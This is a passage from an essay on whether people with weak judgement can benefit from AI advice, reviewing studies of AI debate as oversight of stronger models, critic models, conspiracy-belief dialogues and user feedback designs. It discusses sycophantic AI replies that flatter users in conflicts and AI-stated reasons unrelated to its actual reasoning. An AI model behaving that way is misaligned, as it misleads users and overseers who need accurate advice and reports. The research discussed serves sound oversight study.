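Under the rule in the top row, nobody can improve. Under the next rule, anyone with even a little judgement can. The last rule adds a fixed requirement of 10 points, perhaps for noticing that there is a question at all, which creates a threshold at 50, where the level needed equals the level sought. People above 50 can improve, but those below it are stuck in a vicious circle because reaching any higher level takes more judgement than they have. The bootstrapping problem therefore supports premise 3 only if the real requirement is something like this last rule. Leong suspects that the minimum bar is low, which amounts to guessing that the threshold is near the bottom of the scale.

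The size of the steps matters too. Under the 0.8t rule, a person at 40 can't use advice that would take her straight to 80, because she would already need to be at 64. She can reach 80 in smaller steps. The boy in the *Meno* might have learned nothing if Socrates had begun by telling him that the answer was the diagonal.

A person's answers can sometimes improve even when the amounts are equal. In the small model of taking advice, this happened for someone who rethought each disputed question from scratch, but her gain came from the AI's accuracy rather than from any skill at judging advice.

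### When recognising takes less than knowing

Whether the amounts are equal depends on the question. Suppose the accountant asks the LLM whether her contract obliges her to repay the firm for her professional exams if she leaves this year. She also asks whether she would wrong her two junior colleagues by leaving just before the busy season, when they would have to do her work. She can find the answer to the first question in her contract, but she has no comparable source for the second.

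The most general reply to the bootstrapping problem is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The contract may be 40 pages long, but she can read clause 31 once the LLM points to it. On the juniors, the LLM might remind her that earlier in the conversation she called a former colleague selfish for leaving in the same month. She can see the conflict at once, though she might never have noticed it herself. To resolve it, she has to decide either that the colleague wasn't selfish or that she would be selfish too, and seeing the conflict isn't enough to determine which is right.

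If people can check reasons more easily than conclusions, they should prefer advisers who give reasons. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a prize-winning entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, argues for this. It defines wisdom more narrowly than Johnson and colleagues do, as the ability to form good views on important topics intuitively. An intuition is easy to state but hard to justify, so others have to take it on faith. The essay likens wisdom to the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The policy network picks out promising moves almost instantly but can't explain them, while another part of the program works through how the game might continue.

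People don't yet have good grounds to trust an AI's unexplained judgements, so the essay favours building a "Peter Singer AI", which reasons openly from widely shared moral intuitions, over a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights nobody can verify. This seems right for the accountant. If an LLM just tells her to stay until April, she can only obey or refuse, but if it argues that she accepted the busy season when she took the job and that the juniors can't refuse the extra work, she can consider whether each point is true.

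Yet an argument can be harder to check than it looks. If it has 20 independent premises and she is 95% sure of each, she should be only about 36% sure that all of them are true. The reasons the LLM gives may also have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The essay acknowledges that people often invent reasons for their intuitions afterwards, and one commenter who agreed with it wanted AI that is very good at reporting its actual reasoning. (Leong replied that his own position was the exact opposite of the essay's.) A bigger difficulty is that the essay leaves the final moral judgement to people's own intuitions. This is a sensible safeguard for people with good intuitions, but the bootstrapping problem is about people who lack them.

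Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. In the year 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches someone make many such predictions correctly can conclude that she knows something he doesn't. He can draw the same conclusion about a mechanic who repeatedly fixes broken air conditioners. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others whose records he has never seen.

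The accountant can build up a record of this kind for the LLM's answers about contracts, but not for its answers about what she owed the juniors, because the right answer will never become obvious to everybody. She could use the LLM's record on other subjects instead, if being right about one thing is evidence of being right about another. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, half-jokingly suggests finding economists who believed, while the idea was still unpopular, that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, and then investing wherever they say. If they are good at finding the truth among competing claims in archaeology, they should be good at it in economics too.

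Such an inference gets weaker as the subjects get further apart. Alston counts a source as reliable if it would mostly produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it, so a good record in those situations is weak evidence of reliability in unusual ones. The inference may also be weaker for an AI than for a person. A solicitor who is careful with contracts has lived among other people and probably has a fair sense of what colleagues owe each other, but an LLM's skill with contracts may depend mainly on how much training it had with them.

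A third reply is that she can compare advisers. But a second opinion that merely repeats the first adds nothing, as with the AI that only re-examined the doctor's evidence. Goldman shows that even if the second adviser sometimes disagrees with the first, his agreement adds nothing when he is as likely to repeat the first adviser's mistakes as her correct views. Suppose the first adviser's word makes a claim 80% likely to be true. If the second adviser repeats 90% of her correct views and 90% of her mistakes, his agreement leaves the probability at 80%. If he repeats 90% of her correct views but only 45% of her mistakes, his agreement raises it to 89%.

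A solicitor who reads the contract independently is a good second adviser on the exam fees. On the juniors, two LLMs trained on much the same text, or two friends from the same office, may agree because they absorbed the same attitudes. Goldman warns that a large group of experts can deserve less weight than a small one if its members mostly follow each other. Disagreement is more useful to her than agreement on this question, because a friend who objects may bring up something she had left out, such as the juniors' chance to show what they can do. She can also give less weight to a recruiter who earns a fee if she moves.

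She can also learn from outcomes. If the LLM's answer is that she owes nothing and the firm then takes £3,000 from her last pay packet, she'll trust it less next time. If one of the juniors collapses from overwork, she learns what harm her leaving did, but she still has to judge whether it was her duty to prevent it. She can't settle this by asking herself whether she feels guilty, because a lack of guilt could mean that she did no wrong or that she cares too little about other people.

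For the exam fees, she needs far less judgement to use the advice than to work out the answer herself. For the juniors, the replies cover only part of the problem. She can correct mistakes of fact, contradictions and omissions with fairly little judgement. But deciding how much the juniors' evenings should count against her own plans seems to take the same judgement she was asking for. Alston's circle is harder to avoid here than with the petrol gauge, because she can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements.

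### Questions that no outcome settles

Philosophical questions pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, for developers as well as users. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, points out that AI can become superhuman in fields where developers can give it plenty of data or feedback, such as games, mathematics and programming, while lagging behind in philosophy and long-term strategy. Developers have to recognise good philosophy to reward it in training. If their judgement is poor, they may reward arguments that only sound good, and the AI will then be persuasive on the questions where users are least able to check its arguments.

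An AI could defend its principles of reasoning by saying they have worked well so far. This is a good defence for weather forecasts, because anyone can see whether it rained. But if the dispute is about what counts as a good result, the AI has to use its principles to decide whether they worked, just as Roxanne used her gauge to check the gauge's own accuracy. Writers who share Wei Dai's concern add that such errors could last. If people hand these questions to the first AI systems they trust, the attitudes those systems start with could shape every later one, and people couldn't detect the problem from good performance on checkable tasks.

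Some critics reply that Wei Dai frames the problem too broadly. They argue that people don't need a final answer to every philosophical question, because those who disagree about values can bargain and each get much of what they want. Bargaining works fairly well between people who know what they want, but it helps less when someone wants the wrong thing, since she may bargain very skilfully for it. Defenders of the concern ask only that some people work on it alongside other approaches, because if they are right, the standards everyone uses to judge the current plans may be faulty.

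Other people hope to collect examples and feedback that would teach AI to reason well about questions that are hard to score, or to improve its reasoning through structured debate and similar methods. But somebody has to choose the examples, and that takes judgement, as Aristotle said of selecting the best laws. Wei Dai asks whether AI can get better at reasoning in fields with little data without also becoming much more capable in general, since that might bring dangers people aren't ready for.

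He also sees a more hopeful possibility, which requires less than philosophical wisdom. A competent AI might realise that AI systems aren't yet good enough at philosophy or strategy to build more powerful successors safely, and might help people pause. Recognising that a question is too hard for now takes less judgement than answering it. Similarly, an LLM that can't work out what the accountant owes her colleagues could still point out that she is angry and doesn't have to resign this week.

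She can see the sense in that without any theory of what colleagues owe each other. The delay would give her time to ask the juniors how much extra work they would have. But their answers will matter to her decision only if she already gives their interests some weight. Aristotle thought a person gets this starting point from upbringing and habit. If she doesn't have it, she could follow every step of an argument about what she owes them and find no reason in it to stay.

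## Whether the design of the AI can lower the threshold

So far, the AI has given advice and the accountant has had to judge it. A developer could instead have a second AI criticise the first one's advice, have the AI ask the accountant for her own answer before giving one, or have it give advice only when it is likely to help. If designs like these leave people with less to judge for themselves, the threshold of judgement they need to benefit may be lower.

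To lower the threshold, a design has to make people reject more of the AI's wrong advice without also making them reject more of its right advice. A simple warning that the AI makes mistakes could easily fail to do this. In the small model of taking advice, suppose a person who is right 55% of the time uses an AI that is right 70% of the time, and accepts 80% of its right corrections and 40% of its wrong ones. She ends up right about 74% of the time. If a warning halves both rates, her accuracy falls to 64%. She is no better at telling right advice from wrong, and she has lost much of the benefit of using the AI.

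### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question. A less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the opposing AI will point out the flaw in a bad argument, and the judge only has to see that the objection is sound. The accountant would hear one AI argue for resigning and another for staying.

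Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign it, right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI.

The early results on debate depended on whether the judge could see the same evidence as the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered up to 88% of questions about it correctly, and debate helped weaker AI judges too. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues included tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako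 and Goyal conclude that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, so those gains reflect better information more than better judgement.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 34 people with strong mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with strong sceptical views. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They recorded an answer before questioning either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or a single copy that argued for the right answer about half of the time. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With the single copy, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

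The results for people with mainstream views are the best evidence that a design can improve discrimination. The published figures imply that they corrected 42% of their wrong answers with the single adviser and 43% with a debate, but abandoned 36% of their right answers with the single adviser and only 13% with a debate. Among the sceptics, debate had a smaller advantage that may be due to chance. The sceptics had started out almost as accurate as the others (62% against 64%), so the difference between the groups is little evidence about people with poor judgement.

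The comparison also favours debate, because few people would consult an adviser that is wrong half of the time. Rahman and colleagues report responses to right and wrong advisers separately, so we can estimate how a better adviser would have done. If people had still responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, an adviser that was always right would have brought them to about 84%, and one that was always wrong to about 38%. An adviser that was right 70% of the time would have matched the debate. Many current LLMs are more reliable than that on factual questions, while a debate still gives the wrong answer half of the speaking time.

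This may explain the result of *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people who worked with a model that was already accurate. Some read opposing arguments, and others got guidance from the model on what to research. Neither group did better overall than people who only consulted the model. Debate is probably most useful when people have little reason to expect a single adviser to be right.

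In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while accuracy in a group with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%.

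Much of this gain could be due to chance. People guessing between two answers will be right about half the time, and the debate group happened to start well below that. If everyone had guessed again, accuracy would probably have risen by about nine of the sixteen points. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

Another group read debates and then discussed them with other people. Their accuracy had already risen from 52% to 63% when the discussion began. Across both groups, 61% of the answers after the debate were right, but among the roughly one quarter of people who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Debate therefore seems to leave people with some sense of when to trust their own verdict.

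### How able the judge has to be

Debate could have its own threshold, a minimum level of ability that a judge needs to benefit from it. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton's team found that debate can lower accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, and also when the judge and debaters are the same model. Carro and colleagues' own AI judges roughly fit this pattern. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a far smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. But the human judges improved, even though they presumably knew much less than the debaters. Carro and colleagues call the pattern tentative because they didn't vary the gap in ability directly.

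To help a judge, a design has to make it accept fewer wrong solutions without making it reject more right ones. Elasky and colleagues tested a version in which one AI proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second AI agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI decides whether the solution is correct. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, adding the second AI made judges accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected right ones about as often as before.

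In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution much less often when there was a critic, and summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. Since both problems occurred together, and in only two combinations, the experiment can't show which matters more.

On these results, a judge that is bad at finding mistakes can still judge well if it is willing to check the ones that others find. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving an input that makes it fail, and the judge only has to work through that input. The accountant could check an objection about her savings as easily, by looking at her bank balance, but she has no such easy check for an objection about what she owes her junior colleagues. She might not need a full debate either, because in these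 experiments a single critique brought nearly all of the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable.

Weak judges may do better if the AIs advising them cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. This raised the weakest AI judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two skilled opponents. However, if both AIs make the same mistake, neither will point it out to the judge.

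Repeated checks could also make up for weak judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a checker who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the accountant's checks pass 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If she accepts only claims that pass three independent checks, she accepts 73% of true claims and 6% of false ones, so her discrimination rises from about 2 to about 11.

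But if her checks pass 40% of true claims and 60% of false ones, repeating them lowers her discrimination from 0.67 to 0.30. The threshold for this procedure is therefore a ratio of 1. That is low, because she only has to be slightly more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. Her checks must also be independent, which is harder. If she is angry with her manager, she may make the same mistake in all three.

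### Designs that make the user think

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to answer before they see the AI's answer. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own to compare it with. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that such features can reduce overreliance on AI.

Reducing overreliance on AI isn't enough if people also reject more good advice. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Against Deskilling* that designers have found it easier to make people rely less on AI than to make them rely on it appropriately. The COVID-19 experiment also suggests that answering before seeing advice has a limited effect. All participants gave an answer before consulting the single adviser. When it contradicted them, they switched to its answer in 75% of cases where it was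 right, but also in 51% of cases where it was wrong.

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed a Socratic assistant for moral questions, an AI that helps people examine their reasons instead of telling them what to do. This would avoid part of the bootstrapping problem, since a user who gets no advice doesn't have to recognise good advice. But she still has to be able to answer the questions, as the boy in Plato's *Meno* could by counting the squares in front of him.

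Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested brief questions of this kind in *It Matters How You Say It*, a study of how the wording of advice affects people. They showed 98 people 40 claims, each either true or false. Participants gave an answer and could then ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. The researchers wrote the advice from evidence on Wikipedia. One style stated the key fact, another reasoned step by step, and a third asked a Socratic question. Others left out the crucial detail, changed the subject or mixed in absurdities.

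Across all the styles, accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. The plain fact and the step-by-step explanation were among the most helpful. Socratic questions brought no measurable improvement and took people 18 seconds longer per claim than the plain fact. For the claim that Phil Knight founded ASICS, the question was how Nike and ASICS are connected. Someone who knows little about either company can't answer that, and there was no follow-up question to help. The experiment is weak evidence about questions put to someone who already has most of the facts, as the accountant does about her job. If an LLM asked her what would have to change for her to stay, she might discover that her real complaint is about one project, which the LLM couldn't have told her.

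Absurd advice, such as a description of noble gases as generous and high-class, raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people may examine a claim more closely once they distrust the adviser, but they also give a simpler explanation. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, a person who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, which is better than participants did without advice. Advice that made people more suspicious could raise their scores without improving their ability to tell true claims from false ones. People became more confident after every style of advice, including the styles that didn't make them more accurate.

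### Advisers that speak only when it is likely to help

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes an AI adviser that gives the user less to judge. It is meant for experts, such as radiologists, who make their own decision first. It uses data on an expert's past decisions to estimate how likely she is to be right and how likely she is to accept advice that contradicts her. It gives her this advice only when the expected benefit outweighs the time she would lose dealing with it.

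A simplified version of the calculation applies to a yes-or-no question on which the AI and the expert disagree. Let r be the probability that the AI is right and a the probability that she accepts its answer. If she accepts, she gains a right answer with probability r and loses one with probability 1 − r. If c is the cost of her time, measured in right answers, the AI should speak only when

a(2r − 1) > c.

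For example, if she accepts half of all contradictions and c is 0.1, the AI should speak when it is more than 60% likely to be right. She then needs less discrimination, because the AI has held back much of its wrong advice. Wolczynski and colleagues found that such advisers added more value than ordinary ones and avoided making experts' decisions worse. Their experiments used real data but simulated the experts' behaviour, so people may respond differently.

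The formula also works badly for stubborn users. If a user accepts only 5% of contradictions, the left side can never exceed 0.05, so the AI stays silent even when it is certain that she is wrong. A design that takes her time into account can therefore fail to correct the person who most needs it. Setting c to zero, which the framework allows, removes this problem.

Such an adviser would have difficulty with the accountant's case anyway. It would need a record of her past decisions and whether they were right, and such a record hardly exists for resignations. She might also take its silence as approval.

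### Feedback on how people use AI

Maier and colleagues tried to change people's habits by showing them their own use of an AI. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised fraction arithmetic on ten problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group had no AI during practice either. The other four groups practised with an LLM assistant that gave hints but gave a complete answer only on request.

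One of these four groups had only the assistant. The feedback group also read a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. The note didn't tell them how much help to ask for. The reward group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used only hints or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. The last group got both the feedback and the reward.

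| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI | Average underestimate of own score (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 0.93 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 |
| Feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Reward | 15% | 58% | 0.68 |
| Feedback and reward | 10% | 64% | 0.55 |

Compared with the two groups that had the assistant without feedback, the two that had feedback requested complete answers less often, by about five percentage points, and scored about five points higher on the test. Both results are statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided tests, but the evidence is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores runs from just below zero to almost 11 points. The feedback group also did little better than people who had practised without AI, so feedback may only have stopped the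 assistant from lowering scores. Even that is uncertain, because the group with just the assistant didn't score significantly worse than the group without AI.

Feedback mainly made people less likely to keep asking for complete answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one, 38% with feedback and 39% with the assistant alone. But people who had asked for one asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it.

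The reward made people use the assistant less overall, but it didn't clearly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. Maier and colleagues suggest that the reward gave people a reason to avoid the assistant without helping them decide when they needed it.

Feedback changed what people did but didn't measurably improve their judgement of what they could do. Before the test, they predicted how many of the six questions they would get right. Every group underestimated its score on average, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. This measure was crude, since one person's overestimate cancels out another's underestimate in a group's average. Feedback also made no detectable difference to how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People may have relied on the notes instead of monitoring themselves,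 in which case the benefit could disappear once the notes are gone.

The researchers designed the assistant to give correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether feedback helps people reject wrong ones. But feedback led people to delegate slightly less, so the experiment is more relevant to the threshold in Huang and Vishnoi's model, which depends on how much people delegate.

Feedback would do little to lower the threshold if it helped only people who were already capable. People who were less confident in their arithmetic, or who enjoyed difficult thinking less, asked for more complete answers. Maier and colleagues found no sign that feedback helped these people less than others, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

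### Who chooses the design

Somebody has to choose which of these designs to use, and a person who can't tell good advice from bad may not be able to tell a good adviser from a bad one. If so, her poor judgement still limits her, because she has to use it to choose the design. The participants in the wording study would often have chosen badly. They preferred the style that surrounded the key fact with distracting detail, although its effect on their accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Many also disliked advisers that asked questions.

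A developer, a school or an employer could choose for her, but they would face the same difficulty as Aristotle's lawgivers. She may also try to get around their choice. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that students evade limits on an AI tutor when they can get unrestricted help.

A defender of these designs can reply that the accountant has to choose only once, as with the tax adviser, and that she can get help with the choice. Developers can test a design on questions with known answers before anyone uses it on questions without them. For debate, Elasky and colleagues suggest using such a test to find out whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The accountant can't run this test herself, but she can read a comparison by someone who has.

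Choosing a design once is also risky, because one mistake affects every later answer. Suppose a good design would make her right 80% of the time and a bad one 50%, and she has a 60% chance of picking the good one. She'd be right 68% of the time on average, compared with 60% if she judged each answer with the same skill. But she has a 40% chance of being stuck with the bad design until she notices. If a reliable reviewer raised her chance of picking the good one to 90%, her average would rise to 77%. However, a reviewer who tests designs on claims about masks may learn little about how well they handle her hardest questions.

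The reply is strongest on timing, because the accountant can make the choice while she is calm, months before the quarrel. She can instruct her LLM to give the best case against any plan before it helps her carry it out. When she later asks for a resignation letter, she'll get the case for staying even if she doesn't think to ask for it, though she can delete the instruction in a few seconds.

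## The user who does not want to be corrected

According to premise 5, a person who does not want correction can block any step of the process. For example, an accountant who tells her LLM to argue against her plans can later delete the instruction. How much this matters depends on why the person refuses correction and how firmly.

### Four kinds of unhelpful user

A *saboteur* gives false or empty answers. Suppose the accountant's firm makes departing staff discuss their decision with an AI. She types "fine" to every question, or invents a sick father to end the conversation. A better model might detect that her answers are inconsistent, but it couldn't work out her real situation from them. Follow-up questions may recover a detail that someone left out by accident, but a saboteur won't answer them truthfully.

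A *sincere believer* answers honestly but rejects every challenge. She believes her manager is trying to force her out, no matter what he writes to her. Because she gives her actual reasons, an AI can at least address them.

An *agreement seeker* wants to hear that she is right. If she wants to resign, she asks for reasons to resign, rewords the question until she likes the answer, or tries another model. She may not realise she is doing this. Because she will accept a mistake if it flatters her, she is easier to influence than the sincere believer and therefore at greater risk.

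Finally, a person can ask an AI to *lock in* her present beliefs. The accountant might tell her assistant to hide any message that defends her manager, and to remind her of his faults whenever she wavers. The other three can still change their minds if they hear something convincing, but she has arranged not to hear it.

One person can behave in several of these ways in a single evening. Refusing correction is not always a mistake, and it blocks self-correction only when the user is wrong. The manager may really want the accountant gone, and if she gave in to every objection, she would never hold a view for long.

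### Callicles and Thrasymachus

Plato wrote about two men who stopped cooperating with Socrates, a very good questioner. Socrates usually asks for someone's opinion, gets him to agree to some further statements, and shows that they conflict with it. The person then has to give up either the opinion or one of the statements. This works only if he says what he thinks, because a contradiction between statements he doesn't believe gives him no reason to change his mind.

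In the *Gorgias*, Callicles argues that the strong should by nature have more than the weak, and that the best life is to let one's appetites grow and satisfy them. Socrates welcomes him as an ideal partner because he is frank. But when Socrates asks whether pleasure and goodness are the same thing, Callicles says they are, to avoid contradicting himself. Socrates protests that this spoils the inquiry. Later Callicles admits that he is agreeing only to finish the argument and to please Gorgias, the orator staying with him. Then he refuses to answer, and for a while Socrates has to ask and answer the questions himself.

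In Book I of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. When Socrates asks whether he really believes what he is saying about injustice, Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes. After losing a round of the argument, he says he will just nod along, as people do when old women tell stories. Socrates begs him not to agree against his own opinion, but Thrasymachus does so anyway. Socrates concludes that just people are happier, and Thrasymachus congratulates him on his feast.

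Both men are clever and can follow an argument, so more ability wouldn't have helped them. They lack the willingness that Leong thinks a person mainly needs to clear the minimum bar of wisdom. In a joke at the opening of the *Republic*, Polemarchus asks whether Socrates could persuade people who won't listen, and Glaucon answers that he couldn't.

Plato still sees some value in both conversations. Near the end of the *Gorgias*, Callicles says that Socrates seems to be right but that he isn't quite convinced. Socrates thinks he might be if they examined the same questions often and better. An LLM has an advantage here because it can go over a question without losing patience, as many times as the user comes back to it. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus isn't corrected, but Glaucon, who has been listening, comes away with a better question. He complains that Thrasymachus gave up too soon and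 asks Socrates to start again properly.

### What the extreme case proves

In the small model of taking advice, a user who is right 55% of the time and adopts none of the AI's corrections will still be right 55% of the time, even if the AI never makes a mistake. A user who adopts only the AI's errors that she finds agreeable gets worse. If the AI is right 70% of the time and she accepts half of its wrong corrections and none of its right ones, she falls from 55% to about 47% after one set of questions. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she falls only to about 52%. A better AI slows her decline because it gives her fewer errors to adopt, but it can't make her improve.

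Good AI is therefore not sufficient to make a person wiser, but neither are good books, friends or teachers, since anyone can ignore them too. It doesn't follow that ordinary users will fail to become wiser. Premise 5 is only that a person *can* block every step, and few people refuse as thoroughly as Thrasymachus. In the same model, a user who rejects nine out of ten corrections, right and wrong alike, still improves from 55% to 56.5% if the AI is right 70% of the time. A conclusion about most people would require evidence about how often they refuse corrections, and whether they refuse the ones that matter most.

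### Whether an AI could help people who don't want help

A developer could try to build an AI that helps people reflect even if they don't want to. Two writers on AI safety debated this online, using the example of *metaphilosophy*, the study of which kinds of reasoning lead to right answers in philosophy. Both thought metaphilosophy was important, but they disagreed about what to do if the people operating a powerful AI see no need for it.

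One of them was very pessimistic about that situation. An AI that tries to do what its operators want must learn from them what matters, so if they don't care about metaphilosophy, it will probably learn that metaphilosophy doesn't matter. This writer thought it hopeless to program the AI to care about metaphilosophy directly. Operators would also have little reason to use a system that did something they didn't want. But if they did want to reflect, the AI could help by raising arguments they hadn't considered. This writer therefore saw the problem as mainly social, a matter of convincing people that these questions are hard and deserve their time.

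The other writer answered that getting people to agree and act together is also very hard, so somebody should look for technical solutions as well. This writer compared a person to a badly designed AI, full of security holes and safe only in the narrow range of situations where someone has tested it. An AI that asks such a person the wrong question might change her values for the worse and then act on her answer.

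What the accountant wants tonight may differ from what she would want after calm reflection. An AI that served her reflective wishes could object to her resignation letter and still be helping her. But it would have to guess those wishes from what she says and does now, and someone who rarely reflects gives it little evidence. If it acted on its guesses too often, she could switch to a product that objects less.

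A second online exchange dealt with lock-in. One writer asked how much of the future's potential value people will lose because they never give up a bad idea, or because someone talks them into one and they have their AIs lock it in, and guessed more than 50%. The other guessed about 10% from failures the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. The second writer worried mainly about people's ability to lock in a poor view, and leaned towards restricting some of the binding commitments AI might make possible, while calling such restrictions "paternalistic".

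They disagreed about whether people usually recover from bad ideas. The pessimist had watched people close to them become sure that an election had been stolen, and could not talk them out of it. The pessimist suggested that beliefs can drift as fashions do, because people hold them partly to show which group they belong to. In the past, competition may have favoured groups that reasoned well, but this pressure may disappear if AIs do the competing for everybody. The optimist saw little evidence that such a decline would be permanent.

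These percentages are all guesses about the future of humanity rather than the judgement of one user, but the suggested restriction could also apply to one user. For instance, the accountant's assistant could let her hide messages that defend her manager, but remove the filter after a month unless she renewed it. She would then have to decide again, when she might be calmer.

### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

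The pessimist couldn't talk friends out of a conspiracy theory, but an LLM might. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) with 2,190 Americans who believed one. Each described the theory and their evidence in their own words, then rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and told to argue against them. A control group talked to it about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations took about eight minutes.

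Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first of two studies, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Those who argued with the AI lost about a fifth of their original confidence. When the researchers contacted the first study's participants again ten days and two months later, they found no significant change from the level right after the conversation. The AI also lowered, by about 11 points, belief that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, which is the kind of belief the pessimist's friends held.

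These participants resembled sincere believers, and many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect on such people. In their view, a conspiracy theory meets a need, such as certainty or control, so believers will protect it from counterevidence. Costello and colleagues argue instead that earlier attempts to persuade believers failed because the counterevidence was too general to address each believer's reasons.

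In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton disagrees. He compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and thinks the longings behind the belief remain. Most participants also went on believing. In the first study, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. People who gave their theory the highest rating for personal importance moved less than the others, by about 6 points, but the fact that they moved counts against the idea that committed believers can't respond to evidence at all.

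The experiment is weaker evidence about people who avoid correction. Participants had agreed to take part for pay. The researchers chose the subject, asked for each person's reasons and passed them to the AI, so participants mainly had to read the replies and decide whether to accept them. Someone who would never start such a conversation at home could still do this in a paid survey. Costello and colleagues consider it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

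Later experiments found effects in the same direction. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) extended the method to a centuries-old prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it on theories only days old, about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Little evidence was available yet, and the effects were smaller. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts.

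The same researchers also looked at whether arguing with the AI affected how people judged later events, which is closer to a test of judgement. Two months after the attempt on Trump, police caught another gunman on his property. Participants who had argued with the AI about the first attempt had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But when a gunman attacked a church in Michigan soon after Kirk's death, people who had argued with the AI about Kirk were no less likely than the others to suspect a conspiracy. They did score about 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

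In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on facts than it had in debates about older theories, and more on the case for waiting until more was known. Unlike a fact about one gunman, that advice also applies to the next event. This might explain why the effect carried over from the first attempt on Trump to the second, but not from Kirk's death to the church attack. However, the two attempts on Trump also had far more in common than Kirk's death and the church attack did, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

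### When people prefer agreement

Agreement seekers don't resist the AI, so the danger is that it will agree with them. Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of social sycophancy in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

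Some of these people were presumably right, so their greater confidence wasn't always a mistake. But a model that supports everyone doesn't help people find out whether they are right. If developers train models on users' ratings, or if users move to the models they enjoy, people who want agreement will push other people's AI towards sycophancy as well as their own.

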